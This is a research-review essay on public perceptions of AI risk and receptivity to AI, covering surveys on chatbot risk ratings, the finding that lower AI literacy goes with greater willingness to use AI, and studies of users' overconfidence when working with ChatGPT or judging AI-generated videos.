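Participants' judgements of likelihood look sensible where they can be checked. Everyone who read about students using Waso to write essays against the rules thought this very likely to happen in the real world, while only one person thought so about Waso summarising an article as gibberish. Participants also considered physical harm less likely than other kinds of harm, and this was the least common kind in an earlier analysis of reported incidents. Such reports are an imperfect standard because they leave out incidents nobody noticed,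 but the answers don't suggest that people were guessing.

In the student survey, concrete applications got lower ratings than named risks. In the Waso survey, concrete scenarios brought out a wider range of risks, such as legal trouble, injury and lost money, than a general question, which had mostly produced worries about society. It seems that a concrete case can lower people's overall concern and still help them think of specific things that could go wrong.

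These participants were unusually familiar with AI, perhaps because the invitation mentioned generative AI. Among them, 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew Research Center survey from the same year. Even people experienced with AI, then, had gaps in their awareness.

### Frequent users expect less harm

A smaller survey provides the clearest link between use and low perceived risk. For *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked 123 people in December 2024 how likely a chatbot is to produce various kinds of bad output, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). They also asked how fair and trustworthy chatbots are. The researchers then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers, and settled on three groups.

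| | Hesitant Skeptics (37) | Cautious Trusters (42) | Confident Adopters (44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of discriminatory output | 3.15 | 2.06 | 1.43 |
| Likelihood of unhelpful or false output | 3.80 | 2.76 | 2.16 |
| Likelihood of offensive language | 2.29 | 1.89 | 1.00 |
| Use a chatbot more than once a week | 41% | 62% | 75% |

Based on the percentages, about 74 people used a chatbot more than once a week, of whom 33 were Confident Adopters and 15 were Hesitant Skeptics. Among the other 49 people, 11 were Confident Adopters and 22 were Hesitant Skeptics. After the researchers adjusted for age, income, education and other traits, frequent users had three times the odds of being Confident Adopters that everyone else had.

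Fifteen people used chatbots often but remained sceptical, so frequent use doesn't reliably remove worry. The Cautious Trusters trusted chatbots about as much as the Confident Adopters did, but thought false and discriminatory output more likely. People can apparently rely on a chatbot while expecting it to get things wrong sometimes.

The researchers mainly emphasised differences in frequency of use, but sexual orientation was even more strongly associated with scepticism. Participants who were not heterosexual had about five times the odds of being Hesitant Skeptics. This may be because they have more reason to expect stereotypes about themselves, or recognise them more quickly. If so, at least some of the sceptics' high ratings reflect a risk that really is higher for them. However, only about 27 participants were not heterosexual, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

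Tolsdorf and colleagues had no benchmark for how often chatbots produce the outputs in question. This matters most for the Confident Adopters' rating of offensive language. Their average of exactly 1.00 means that all 44 of them chose "very unlikely" for each of four items, which included threats, insults and swearing. Chatbots have certainly produced all three, but the rating does not necessarily show that the adopters overlooked the risk, because the question did not specify how many answers to consider. Some offensive output is practically certain across millions of conversations, but it is probably very unlikely in any single answer to an ordinary request. A sceptic and an adopter could therefore agree completely about the facts and still choose different ratings.

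The same problem affects ratings of the risk from false information. As with Maria and Tom, the right rating also depends on what each person uses the chatbot for. Frequent users may well have learned which tasks a chatbot does badly and stopped giving it those tasks. Their low ratings would then be correct for their own use, but too low for a beginner who uses it for any task.

Cause and effect could also run the other way, since someone who expects false answers has little reason to use a chatbot every day. The grouping is somewhat uncertain too. One measure of statistical fit favoured five groups, but the researchers preferred three, partly because they were easier to interpret. The survey is good evidence that users differ, but much weaker evidence that using chatbots makes them less aware of risks.

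### Tests with right answers

Expert opinion is one possible standard for checking users' ratings. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 AI risks, and students or chatbot users could easily be asked the same questions. But these experts specialise in AI risk and have no track record of accurate forecasts. The researchers also warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more concerned than other experts. A student who gave lower ratings might therefore be underestimating the risks or be more accurate than the experts.

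Detecting text written by AI is a much better test, because the researchers know who wrote each text, and it is relevant to risks such as plagiarism and fake news. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), people who rarely or never used language models, the systems behind chatbots, were bad at this task but very sure of their answers. The researchers found five people who were very good at it, even when the researchers had tried to disguise the AI's text by rewording it. All five often used language models for writing or editing.

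Practice seems to make people better at recognising a chatbot's style, as we would expect from the more favourable reading of the student survey. But the researchers singled out the five frequent users for their high performance, and others may be worse. Recognising a chatbot's style also doesn't help anyone judge a medical tool or a company's privacy policy.

Other digital experience seems to help less. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Chein and colleagues in which people's use of smartphones and social media did not predict how well they could tell AI text from human text. Only fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without prior knowledge, was strongly related to success. Seeing more human and AI text mixed together online didn't help either, and may make AI text seem more human.

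These results are compatible if people need feedback to learn to recognise AI text. An editor who works with a chatbot every day sees hundreds of texts that she knows came from AI, so she can learn what they have in common. Someone scrolling through social media rarely finds out which posts came from AI, so they have little to learn from. Feedback should matter for other risks too. People who use a chatbot daily can learn how often it gets things wrong if they check its answers, but they get no feedback on what the company does with their conversations. Frequent users should therefore be good at judging the kinds of errors they check for, but no better than anyone else at judging the risks of data collection, which is roughly where participants in the Waso survey had gaps.

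## Why people who know less about AI can be more willing to use it

It is natural to expect people who know a lot about AI to be the keenest to use it, since frequent users can learn which errors to expect from a chatbot. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) asked 301 online respondents about this in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. They found that 64% expected people with more knowledge to want to use AI more, and 17% expected them to want to use it less. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who know more about AI.

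The three marketing researchers found that people who did worse on a test of AI knowledge were usually more receptive to AI. They discovered this by accident, as Longoni explained in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2025). Reviewers of a different paper had asked the team to take AI knowledge into account, so they wrote a test and checked that it worked by looking at whether high scorers were more open to AI. High scorers were less open to it, and the team got the same result each time they repeated the study.

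### The two tests

The first test has 25 multiple-choice questions. Tully and colleagues started with 47 and dropped those that data scientists, programmers or ChatGPT flagged as irrelevant, unclear or likely to go out of date. One question asks for the name of the step in which a trained model makes a prediction from new data (inference). Others test knowledge of digital life more than AI, such as where "the cloud" stores data or whether it is wise to keep passwords in a phone's notes. Someone who guessed every answer would get about 7.5 right.

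For the second test, the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT wrote 17 questions, one for each skill that earlier researchers had identified as the core of AI literacy. The test is fairly easy. For example, people have to pick which of four things does not use AI (a basic calculator) and which future use of AI is unlikely (time travel). Someone guessing would get about 4 questions right, and the average score in the studies was between 10 and 13.

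A few of the questions in the 17-question test are close to matters of opinion. For the one about what AI typically excels at, the right answer is pattern recognition, and "creativity" is wrong. Someone who has been impressed by a chatbot's poems might get this question wrong and is probably also keen to use AI. Such questions would create part of the link between low scores and willingness to use AI. To check, the researchers separated the questions about limits and ethics, including this one, from the technical questions. Low scores on either set went with higher receptivity, so the questions closer to opinion can't be the whole explanation.

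### Seven studies

| Study | Participants | Test | What they rated or reported | Change per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | 25 questions | Willingness to use a chatbot for assignments (1–5) | −0.05 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | 17 questions | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months (1–5) | −0.09 |
| 4 | 1,006 people, representative of the US | 25 questions | Preference for AI over a human in five tasks (1–7) | −0.10 |
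| 5 | 1,000 online participants | 17 questions | Readiness to adopt AI (1–7) | −0.04 |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | 25 questions | Preference for AI over a human in 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.05 |
| 7 | 1,006 members of a consumer panel | 17 questions | Preference for AI over a human in ten tasks (1–7) | −0.12 or +0.08, depending on the tasks |

Study 1 compared 27 countries instead of individuals. The researchers measured knowledge with an index of each country's AI "talent", which combines indicators such as AI job titles, programming activity and coursework. They measured receptivity with a 2021 poll by the research company Ipsos, averaging the shares of people who agreed with four statements, including that AI products make their lives easier. Where the talent score was twice as high, average agreement was about 6 percentage points lower. Adjusting for life expectancy, education and income reduced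 the difference to about 4 points, which was still statistically significant.

This is weak evidence about individuals, so the studies of individuals matter more. A country can have a hundred thousand AI engineers and tens of millions of people who don't know how AI works, and the opinions in the poll come mostly from the second group.

In Study 2, students saw a page that ChatGPT had written about a recent war. They then said how they would use such a tool for four assignments, including a poem about falling in love in Venice and a report on the start of the First World War. Their answers ranged from not using it to handing in its text unchanged. Students with lower test scores were willing to leave more of the work to the chatbot. 42% of the students failed a question that checked whether they were reading the instructions. The researchers kept these students in the analysis because failing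 the question was related to the test score, and the result was still significant without them.

The link was strongest in Study 4. Participants said whether they would prefer a human or an AI algorithm to do things like design a business plan, train new employees or come up with a funny story. Someone with 18 correct answers would be expected to rate AI one point lower than someone with 8. Someone who answers 3 instead of 2 on this scale is more receptive to AI but still prefers the human.

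The researchers also tested whether something other than AI knowledge explained the result. In Study 3, they gave participants 20 questions on history, biology, geography and literature, and measured how ready they were to adopt new technology and how much they valued making their own choices. Adjusting for these measures and for gender changed the slope only from −0.09 to −0.11. People who scored higher on AI knowledge were more ready to adopt new technology in general, so a dislike of new technology doesn't explain their reluctance to use AI.

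### Magic and awe

According to Tully and colleagues, people who know less about AI can be more willing to use it because they feel awe at what it does. AI now does things that seem to require human traits, such as a sense of humour or empathy. Someone who knows how a language model works can see that it writes a joke by drawing on patterns in its training data, without finding anything funny. AI seems magical to people who don't have this explanation, and the sense of magic leads to awe, the feeling of meeting something too vast to fit one's understanding of the world.

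The researchers measured the sense of magic by asking people how far they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". In Study 4, ratings on this seven-point scale were 0.09 points lower for each extra correct answer on the test. The whole link between test scores and receptivity was −0.10 per correct answer, and an estimated −0.01 to −0.03 of that ran through the magic ratings. The sense of magic could therefore account for perhaps a tenth to a third of the link in Study 4, so most of the link must have another source.

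In Study 5, which also measured awe, the chain explained the link better. The part that ran through magic and then awe was between −0.02 and −0.05 per correct answer. The whole link was −0.04, so the chain could account for all of it.

Both calculations use ratings people gave in the same survey, so they can't show that awe causes receptivity. People who enjoy using AI may describe it in grander terms. A better test is to change how magical AI seems and see whether people become more willing to use it. The researchers report a similar experiment in an appendix. They described AI-generated music to 1,032 people as either "enchanting and magical" or "practical and efficient", and asked how likely they would be to have AI write a song for a friend's birthday.

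The magical description made people no more willing to use AI than the practical one. Low scorers were more willing overall, and the link between score and willingness was somewhat stronger among people who read the magical description (a correlation of −0.12, compared with −0.06), but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The paper's most direct test of the explanation therefore didn't support it, though a few sentences may be too little to make anyone feel awe.

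*A double-edged impact of AI literacy* (Na, Liu and Yan, 2026) describes two experiments by Li, Han and Yuan that offer some outside support. People with lower AI literacy were also more accepting of AI in these experiments, and feelings of mystique and awe again explained the link.

### Less fear and less enthusiasm

These results and the German finding that people who know more about AI see less risk in it can both be true, even though we would expect people who see less risk to be more willing to use AI. Study 5 shows why, as its researchers asked the same 1,000 people about their fears, their view of AI's abilities and their readiness to adopt it.

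Four statements measured fear: that AI will make us lose our humanity, turn against humans, make humans obsolete, and make people lose the ability to connect with each other. For capability, participants rated whether AI could do seven things, such as compose a song, drive a car or write a news article. All ratings used seven-point scales. The table shows what the results predict for two people whose test scores differ by five points, for example 10 and 15 out of 17.

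| Rating (1–7) | Change per extra correct answer | Change for five more | Plausible range for five more (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of AI's effect on humanity | −0.09 | −0.45 | −0.65 to −0.20 |
| AI's capability | +0.07 | +0.35 | +0.20 to +0.50 |
| AI seems magical | −0.13 | −0.65 | −0.85 to −0.50 |
| Awe | −0.14 | −0.70 | −0.90 to −0.50 |
| Readiness to adopt AI | −0.04 | −0.20 | −0.35 to −0.05 |

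The person with 15 correct answers is less afraid of AI and thinks it can do more, but is slightly less ready to adopt it. The difference of 0.20 is small, equivalent to one in five high scorers marking each statement one step lower. A gap of five correct answers is large for this sample, more than twice the standard deviation, so most participants' scores would differ by less.

So the study agrees with the German research on perceived risk. The two results seem to conflict only if we assume that people decide whether to use AI by how dangerous they think it is. Knowing more about AI may make people less afraid of it and more confident that it works, but also less keen to use it, just as someone who knows how a magic trick works may be less keen to see it.

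The statistics fit this account. When the researchers adjusted for people's fear of AI and how capable they thought it was, the negative link between test scores and readiness to use it became stronger. We would expect this if high scorers' lower fear and higher opinion of AI's abilities make them more willing to use it, while something else, perhaps a lack of awe, makes them less willing.

Low scorers reported more awe of AI but also more fear of it, which the affect heuristic doesn't explain as easily. If they simply judged AI by a good feeling, they should fear it less. Awe may be a mixed feeling, like the one people have about a thunderstorm.

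The measure of readiness is the weakest part of the study. It consists of the four statements from the Ipsos poll, none of which is about wanting to use AI. One is that AI will "profoundly change my daily life" within three to five years, and a translator who expects to lose her job to AI could fully agree with it. Another is that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, which is partly a judgment of risk. In the comparison of countries, people agreed with this statement less where there was more AI talent, which goes against the German finding, but only at the level of countries. For Study 5, the researchers report only the average of the four statements, so it isn't clear which ones low scorers agreed with more.

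Knowledge of AI is less clearly linked to views of its capability than to fear of it. When the researchers asked another 203 people whether AI could do the 26 tasks from Study 6, people who scored high and low on AI knowledge gave about the same ratings. A separate group of 202 people rated how ethical it would be to have AI do these tasks, and high scorers rated it as more ethical than low scorers did. So moral objections don't seem to explain why high scorers prefer a human.

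Study 5 doesn't show that high scorers underestimate the risks either, because nobody knows the true chance that AI will turn against humans or make them obsolete.

### When the link reverses

If AI seems magical because it does things that appear to need human traits, the link between knowing less about AI and being more willing to use it should weaken for tasks that don't need those traits. Study 6 supported this. The researchers had a separate group of people rate each of the 26 tasks on a seven-point scale, from requiring traits that only humans have to requiring traits that humans and AI share, such as logic. For an average task, preference for AI fell by 0.05 with each extra correct answer. For a task rated one point closer than average to the "shared" end, it fell by only about 0.01.

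The tasks in Study 6 differed in many other ways, so for Study 7 the researchers used ten matched pairs of tasks. In journalism, the more human task was writing an opinionated editorial and the other was checking facts and sources. In health care, the pair was end-of-life counselling and analysing test results. Each participant saw only one kind of task.

People who knew more about AI were more willing to have it check facts or analyse test results, but less willing to have it do more human tasks, such as writing editorials or counselling the dying. Five more correct answers went with a fall of 0.60 in the preference for AI on the more human tasks and a rise of 0.40 on the others.

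Whether people who know less about AI are more receptive to it depends on which tasks researchers ask about. A survey mostly about tasks involving spreadsheets and blood tests would have found them less receptive than people who know more.

The magic explanation fits the reversal, but so does the simpler explanation that people who know more about AI distinguish more sharply between the tasks they think suit it and those they don't. According to the published slopes, people with 15 correct answers would rate AI about 2.1 points lower for the human tasks than for the other tasks. For people with 5 correct answers, the gap would be about 0.2 points.

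Some low scorers may not have been paying attention. Five correct answers is barely better than guessing, and someone who clicks through a survey at random will do badly on the test and give similar ratings to every kind of task. The researchers admitted only people who passed two attention checks at the start, which should have removed the worst cases, but people can lose interest later.

If high scorers really are more discerning, their willingness to use AI may match how well it does each task, but Study 7 didn't measure AI's performance. In slides for an October 2025 webinar, Tully and colleagues warned companies that employees who know little about AI may adopt it uncritically, while those who know a lot may lose interest and miss good uses.

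### Which tools people had used

Most of the seven studies asked what people would like or prefer. Only Study 3 asked what they had used, so it is especially important to the claim that people who know less about AI are quicker to take it up. *Those Who Know Less About AI are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), the researchers' summary for the American Marketing Association, makes that claim broadly.

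Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the public data from Study 3. Participants had reported how often they used five kinds of AI tool: writing assistants such as ChatGPT, image generators, productivity tools, website design services, and health apps such as those for meditation. Tully and colleagues had averaged the five answers, which mixes how often people use a familiar tool with whether they have ever tried an unfamiliar one. About two-thirds of participants had used a writing assistant, and answers about that tool covered the whole range from "never" to weekly. Between 65% and 78% had never used each of the other tools.

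Inouzhe Valdes first confirmed that people with low test scores used AI more across all five tools combined. He then analysed writing assistants separately, using a model that treats the answers as ranked categories instead of evenly spaced numbers, and adjusted for age, income, gender, general knowledge and the desire for autonomy. Lower scores were strongly linked to greater use of the other four tools (a coefficient of −0.377, p < 0.001), but were not significantly linked to use of writing assistants (−0.090, p = 0.387).

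The model predicts that as test scores rise from very low to very high (two standard deviations below and above the average), the chance that a person has never used a given tool of a less common kind rises from 50% to 82%. For writing assistants, it rises only from 27% to 35%.

The result for writing assistants depends on the adjustments used. When Inouzhe Valdes used the original paper's adjustments, which include readiness to adopt technology but leave out age and income, low scorers used writing assistants significantly more (−0.290, p = 0.010). The link for the other tools also became stronger (−0.502). This makes sense because people who like new technology tend to score higher and use more AI, which hides part of any negative link unless the analysis adjusts for it. People who know more about AI probably use writing assistants less than others who are equally keen on technology, but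 the data don't show a clear difference among people in general.

A real link is harder to detect for writing assistants, because there is only one question about them and four about the other tools. Inouzhe Valdes chose to divide the tools after the data were public, and didn't register the analysis in advance. But the division is obvious, and the contrast appears with both sets of adjustments.

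Careless answers could explain this result too. When most people's true answer is "never", a random answer can only make use look higher. Careless participants would also do badly on the test. With writing assistants, where true answers are spread across the scale, random answers would change the average much less. This would produce roughly the pattern that Inouzhe Valdes found. However, the link remained after adjustment for scores on a general knowledge test, which counts against this explanation because careless participants should have done badly on that test too.

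After the reanalysis, Study 3 is decent evidence that people who know less about AI are more likely to have tried several less common AI products. It is poor evidence that they use AI more in general, and it provides little information about how often they return to a product. The reanalysis doesn't affect the studies of preferences, in which low scorers were more willing to let AI do tasks that seem to need a human.

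Other research also makes it unlikely that people who know less about AI are generally more willing to use it. In a US poll by YouGov in April 2026, 41% of people who use AI daily knew that "LLM" stands for "large language model", compared with 34% of all Americans. This was only one question, about an abbreviation that frequent users have more chances to come across, but we would not expect this result if ignorance were a major reason for using AI. *Gauging support for autonomous delivery drones powered by artificial intelligence*, a survey in Singapore, cites two earlier studies that tested people's knowledge and found the same tendency. In one, people in several Arab countries who knew more about AI were more inclined to use medical AI, and in the other, people who knew more about autonomous vehicles were more supportive of them.

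The kind of knowledge people have about AI may also matter. In *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), people who scored higher on understanding of AI ethics were less accepting of AI for personal uses, while people who often used generative AI were more accepting of it.

### Two routes from literacy to willingness

Some researchers find that AI literacy makes people more willing to use AI, and others find the reverse. Na and colleagues suggested that this is because literacy has two opposing effects. People who understand AI see more of the good it can do for society, which makes them more willing to use it, but they also see more of its risks, which makes them less willing. The overall result depends on which effect is larger, and this could differ between products.

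The researchers surveyed 441 people in China about chat-based AI, used for everyday conversation, entertainment and emotional companionship, and medical AI, which included online consultations, diagnostic tools and surgical robots. All ratings used seven-point scales. Participants also rated their own AI literacy by responding to statements such as "I can evaluate the pros and cons of using artificial intelligence".

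Each extra point of self-rated literacy went with 0.86 more perceived social good and 0.26 more perceived risk. For chat-based AI, each extra point of perceived social good went with 0.36 more willingness, and each extra point of perceived risk with 0.12 less. For medical AI, perceived risk mattered more, with willingness 0.30 lower per point, while perceived social good made no significant difference (0.05). Literacy's contribution to willingness through each perception is the link between literacy and that perception multiplied by the link between that perception and willingness.

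| Change in willingness for one more point of self-rated literacy | Chat-based AI | Medical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Through perceived social good | +0.32 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Through perceived risk | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| Not through either | +0.22 | +0.27 |
| Total | +0.50 | +0.23 |

Na and colleagues call the effect of AI literacy "double-edged" because it raises willingness to use AI through perceived social good and lowers it through perceived risk. The gain is much larger than the loss, about ten times as large for chat-based AI. The loss is larger for medical AI, but people who rated their literacy higher were still more willing to use it overall. Perceived social good and perceived risk leave a substantial part of the link between literacy and willingness unexplained, especially for medical AI.

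The model also doesn't explain Tully and colleagues' results. In their Study 5, people with higher test scores feared AI less, while in the Chinese survey, people with higher self-rated literacy saw more risk. If anything, less fear should have made the high scorers more willing to use AI, so perceived risk can't be why they were less willing.

The results more likely conflict because the two teams measured different things. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure people's competence with generative AI, combined three comparisons of tested and self-rated AI literacy and found an average correlation of 0.055, which isn't distinguishable from zero. As the German test of smart-home customers suggested, people who say they understand AI may mostly be people who like it, and they would probably want to use it.

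The strong link between self-rated literacy and perceived social good (a correlation of 0.66) could have a similar cause. Someone enthusiastic about AI will readily agree both that she understands it and that it benefits society. Enthusiasm doesn't explain the link with perceived risk as easily, but that link is weak (a correlation of 0.10). Participants also rated their own literacy at 5.83 out of 7 on average, with little variation, so the survey mostly compares people who feel competent with people who feel very competent. It provides little evidence about people who feel they know nothing about AI.

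## When users feel more capable than they are

People who rate their own AI literacy highly are partly reporting how competent they feel, and that feeling may affect their view of AI regardless of what they know. Someone who is sure she can catch a chatbot's mistakes has little reason to worry about them and will probably expect good results. If she overestimates her ability, she may also misjudge the risks and benefits of using AI. Said and colleagues studied both confidence and knowledge in 2023, but many surveys ask only for self-rated knowledge.

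### Three forms of overconfidence

Suppose Lena takes a 20-question quiz and gets 12 right. If she believes she got 16 right, her estimate is 4 too high, which psychologists call overestimation. If she thinks she did better than 70 out of 100 people but did better than only 50, she ranks herself 20 percentile points too high, which is overplacement. Overprecision is being too sure of particular judgments. If she says she is 90% sure of her answers on average, but only 60% are right, she is overprecise by 30 percentage points. This measure of overprecision overlaps with overestimation, because both compare a belief with the share of right answers.

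People can be overconfident in one way and underconfident in another. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research by Don Moore and Paul Healy in which people who took difficult quizzes overestimated their scores but ranked themselves too low. On easy quizzes they did the reverse. This is probably because people know less about others than about themselves, so they forget that a hard quiz is hard for everyone.

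The difference matters for AI because a user who is too sure that a chatbot's wrong answer is right (overprecision) won't check it, while one who overrates herself compared with other people (overplacement) may accept that chatbots mislead people but think it mostly happens to others.

### Reasoning problems solved with ChatGPT

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues tested how well people judge their own work with AI in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024; published as a journal article in 2026). They gave 246 people in the United States 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. Each problem appeared next to a ChatGPT window, and participants had to send at least one prompt per problem. Afterwards, participants estimated how many problems they had solved.

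In a second study, the researchers promised extra pay for accurate estimates, in case people had not bothered to think about them. They also added a group that worked without AI.

| Average out of 20 | Solved | Thought they had solved | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT, first study (246) | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
| With ChatGPT, second study (245) | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Without AI, second study (207) | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

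ChatGPT clearly helped people solve more problems. In earlier research, 3,543 people attempted the same problems without it and solved an average of 9.45, about three and a half fewer than the AI users in the first study. Those users did slightly worse than ChatGPT alone, which averaged 13.65.

Unlike most surveys of perceived risk, the first study could compare people's perceptions with a count of their errors. The AI users thought they had made three or four mistakes but had made seven, so they saw only about half of the risk of error. Their certainty about individual answers gave them little warning. On a scale from 0 to 100, they were on average 82 sure of their right answers and 77 sure of their wrong ones. If we pick one right and one wrong answer by the same person at random, the person was surer of the right one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers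 asked how they had used the chatbot, 59% described relying on it heavily, for example by pasting in the question and accepting the answer.

But in the second study, the group without AI overestimated their scores by just as much as the group with it, so the study doesn't show that AI makes people more overconfident. The problems were hard, and people tend to overestimate their scores on hard tests with or without help.

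The most widely reported result was that people with higher AI literacy judged themselves less accurately. Fernandes and colleagues measured literacy by asking people to rate themselves on 31 statements about technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use of AI. Only technical understanding correlated significantly with overestimation in both studies (0.21 and 0.20). Critical appraisal correlated more weakly, and significantly only in the second study, while practical use did not correlate significantly in either. A correlation of 0.2 means that self-rated technical understanding accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. In the first study, someone one standard deviation above average in technical understanding would be expected to overestimate by about 0.8 of a problem more than someone with average understanding.

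General confidence may explain part of this link, because people who tend to rate their abilities highly will say both that they understand AI and that they solved most of the problems. Participants also filled in the literacy questionnaire after the problems, so those who thought the task had gone well may have given themselves higher ratings. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) gives another reason for caution, since it found that students' ratings of their own AI skills did not predict how they handled a language model during a science task or how well they did.

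In the second study, people who claimed more technical understanding of AI were also worse at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones (a correlation of −0.21). This is harder to explain as a habit of rating oneself highly. The link was weaker and not significant in the first study (−0.10). It may reflect a real weakness among people who feel they understand AI, or some of them may just have moved the confidence slider close to "certain" for every problem, leaving little room for their confidence to differ between right and wrong answers.

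### A reversed Dunning-Kruger effect?

In 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that the people who did worst on tests of reasoning and grammar overestimated themselves the most. They argued that recognising a good answer takes the same skills as producing one. *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news release from the Finnish research institute HIIT, described a "reversal" of this effect in work by Fernandes and colleagues. The idea spread through headlines such as Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*.

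In the first study, the people who did best overestimated themselves the least, whereas a true reversal of the Dunning-Kruger effect would have them overestimate themselves the most. The 110 people in the lowest group solved 10.8 problems on average and thought they had solved 15.3, an overestimate of 4.5. The 22 people in the top group all solved 16 and thought they had solved 17.7 on average, an overestimate of 1.7. The supposed reversal is about AI literacy, but self-rated technical understanding had almost no correlation with the number of problems people solved (−0.06), so the people who felt they understood AI were not the skilled ones in Kruger and Dunning's sense.

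In their own article, Fernandes and colleagues make the more careful claim that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappears when people use AI. They fitted a statistical model that separates a general tendency to overestimate, which is the same for everyone, from noise in people's sense of their own skill. The effect requires both, with a noise value above 1. The noise value was 1.78 for the earlier sample without AI and 1.01 for the AI users. In the second study, it was 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with it. A general tendency to overestimate can still produce larger errors among low scorers, because someone who solved 16 of 20 problems can't overestimate by more than 4.

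In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026) criticised another popular reading, that AI strengthens the Dunning-Kruger effect by making the least able people even more overconfident. His argument also counts against the idea that AI reverses the effect, because both readings assume a single relationship between skill and confidence. Koch argues that when people use AI, we have to distinguish what they produce, what they understand, how able they think they are, and how accurate that belief is. For example, a weak student can hand in a polished essay written with AI and judge her own ability by it. Her work is then much better and her opinion of herself is higher, but her understanding has hardly changed.

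The article synthesizes other people's studies and has no new data. Koch also says that the gap between self-assessment and performance widens with AI, which the second study did not find. But he collects some useful evidence that confidence can grow without knowledge. In experiments with 301 people, longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers, but no better at telling which were correct. In another experiment, people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence that an AI system expressed, and their confidence stayed higher after the system was gone.

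### Telling AI videos from real ones

Xue and colleagues measured all three forms of overconfidence in the same people. They showed 18 short, silent videos of everyday scenes to 973 American adults. Half of the videos were made with AI tools such as Sora 2 and Veo 3. Participants first estimated how many they would identify correctly and where they would rank among 100 American adults. After each video, they said whether it was AI-generated and how sure they were.

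Participants were right 62.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On average they had expected 61.9%, and their certainty averaged 63.7%, so as a group they showed no significant overestimation or overprecision. They ranked themselves 12.8 percentile points above their actual rank among participants, but they had been asked to compare themselves with American adults in general. If people who take online studies are better than average at spotting AI videos, some of them may have been right to rank themselves so high.

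People who reported more AI literacy or used generative AI more often identified more videos correctly, but they were also more overconfident in all three ways. So a person can be both more skilled and more overconfident than average, which a survey with only one measure of "knowledge" would not show. On the reasoning problems, by contrast, people who claimed more technical understanding did no better than others.

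Literacy was again self-reported, with three questions focused on detecting AI content. Someone who says she is good at detecting AI content will naturally expect to do well when asked to detect it, so the two answers measure nearly the same thing. The result for frequency of use doesn't have this problem and may be more informative, though the link was weaker. A rise of one standard deviation in use went with a rise of 0.11 to 0.16 standard deviations in overconfidence, compared with 0.26 to 0.48 for literacy.

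When the researchers considered all three forms of overconfidence together, only overprecision was still linked to a greater willingness to share videos with family or friends when people believed they were real. When people believed a video was AI-generated, more overprecise judgments were linked to less willingness to share it. Being too sure may therefore make people act on their first impression of whether a video is real. This could do some harm when the impression is wrong, but the study measured intentions and can't show that certainty caused them.

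### Why subtracting a score from a self-rating misleads

Xue and colleagues also divided participants into four groups by accuracy. The lowest group expected to get 59% of the videos right and got 45%, while the top group expected 64% and got 82%. This looks like the Dunning-Kruger pattern, but some of it would appear even if everyone judged themselves perfectly.

Imagine a hundred people who are equally good at spotting AI videos. Each would get 62% right in the long run, and each correctly says so. They watch 18 videos, and some are luckier than others. A person who gets 8 right (44%) seems to overestimate herself by 18 points, and a person who gets 14 right (78%) seems to underestimate himself by 16. A graph would make the worst performers look overconfident and the best look too modest, although everyone judged their own ability correctly.

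With so few videos, luck affects scores a lot. If everyone had equal ability, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and the actual figure was 14. The lowest group scored worse than they would be expected to by guessing, so some of its members were probably unlucky.

Overestimation is calculated by subtracting a person's score from their self-estimate, so anything that lowers the score, including bad luck, raises overestimation by the same amount. If self-estimates and scores are unrelated and equally spread out, overestimation will still correlate with the score at −0.71. In Fernandes and colleagues' first study, overestimation had a correlation of −0.43 with the score and 0.72 with the self-estimate. Both correlations follow from how widely the scores and self-estimates varied and how closely they were related, so they provide no further evidence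 about who is overconfident.

The link with literacy is different because literacy isn't part of the subtraction. Luck on the problems is unrelated to how well people say they understand AI, so it can't create that link. In both studies, roughly four-fifths of the link came from higher self-estimates. The rest came from slightly lower scores, a difference too close to zero to mean much. The result is mostly that people who say they understand AI also say they did well.

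Das, Leduc and Guha (2026), in *Conditional Endorsement*, used a better method on data from 10,455 Canadian adults who took an international test of literacy, numeracy and problem solving, then estimated what share of the questions they got right. Among people with the same measured skill, they counted the tenth who rated themselves highest as overconfident. By this measure, 12.1% of men and 8.3% of women were overconfident. People who used digital technology more at home did not rate themselves significantly higher than others with the same skill.

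Comparing people with equal scores doesn't completely remove the problem. Adults with a bachelor's degree rated themselves higher than others with the same score, but a test score measures skill imperfectly. If graduates are somewhat more skilled than others with the same score, some of their extra confidence is justified. The test also had nothing to do with AI, but the same comparison would be easy to make in studies of AI users and would be more convincing than a difference score.

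### From confidence to perceived benefit

A rough comparison from Fernandes and colleagues' first study suggests that participants also overestimated how much ChatGPT had helped them. On average, they thought they had solved 16.5 problems with ChatGPT and would have solved 11.6 without AI, a perceived gain of about 4.9. The actual gain was about 3.5 compared with the earlier sample that worked unaided, and only 1.4 if participants were right that they could have solved 11.6 on their own.

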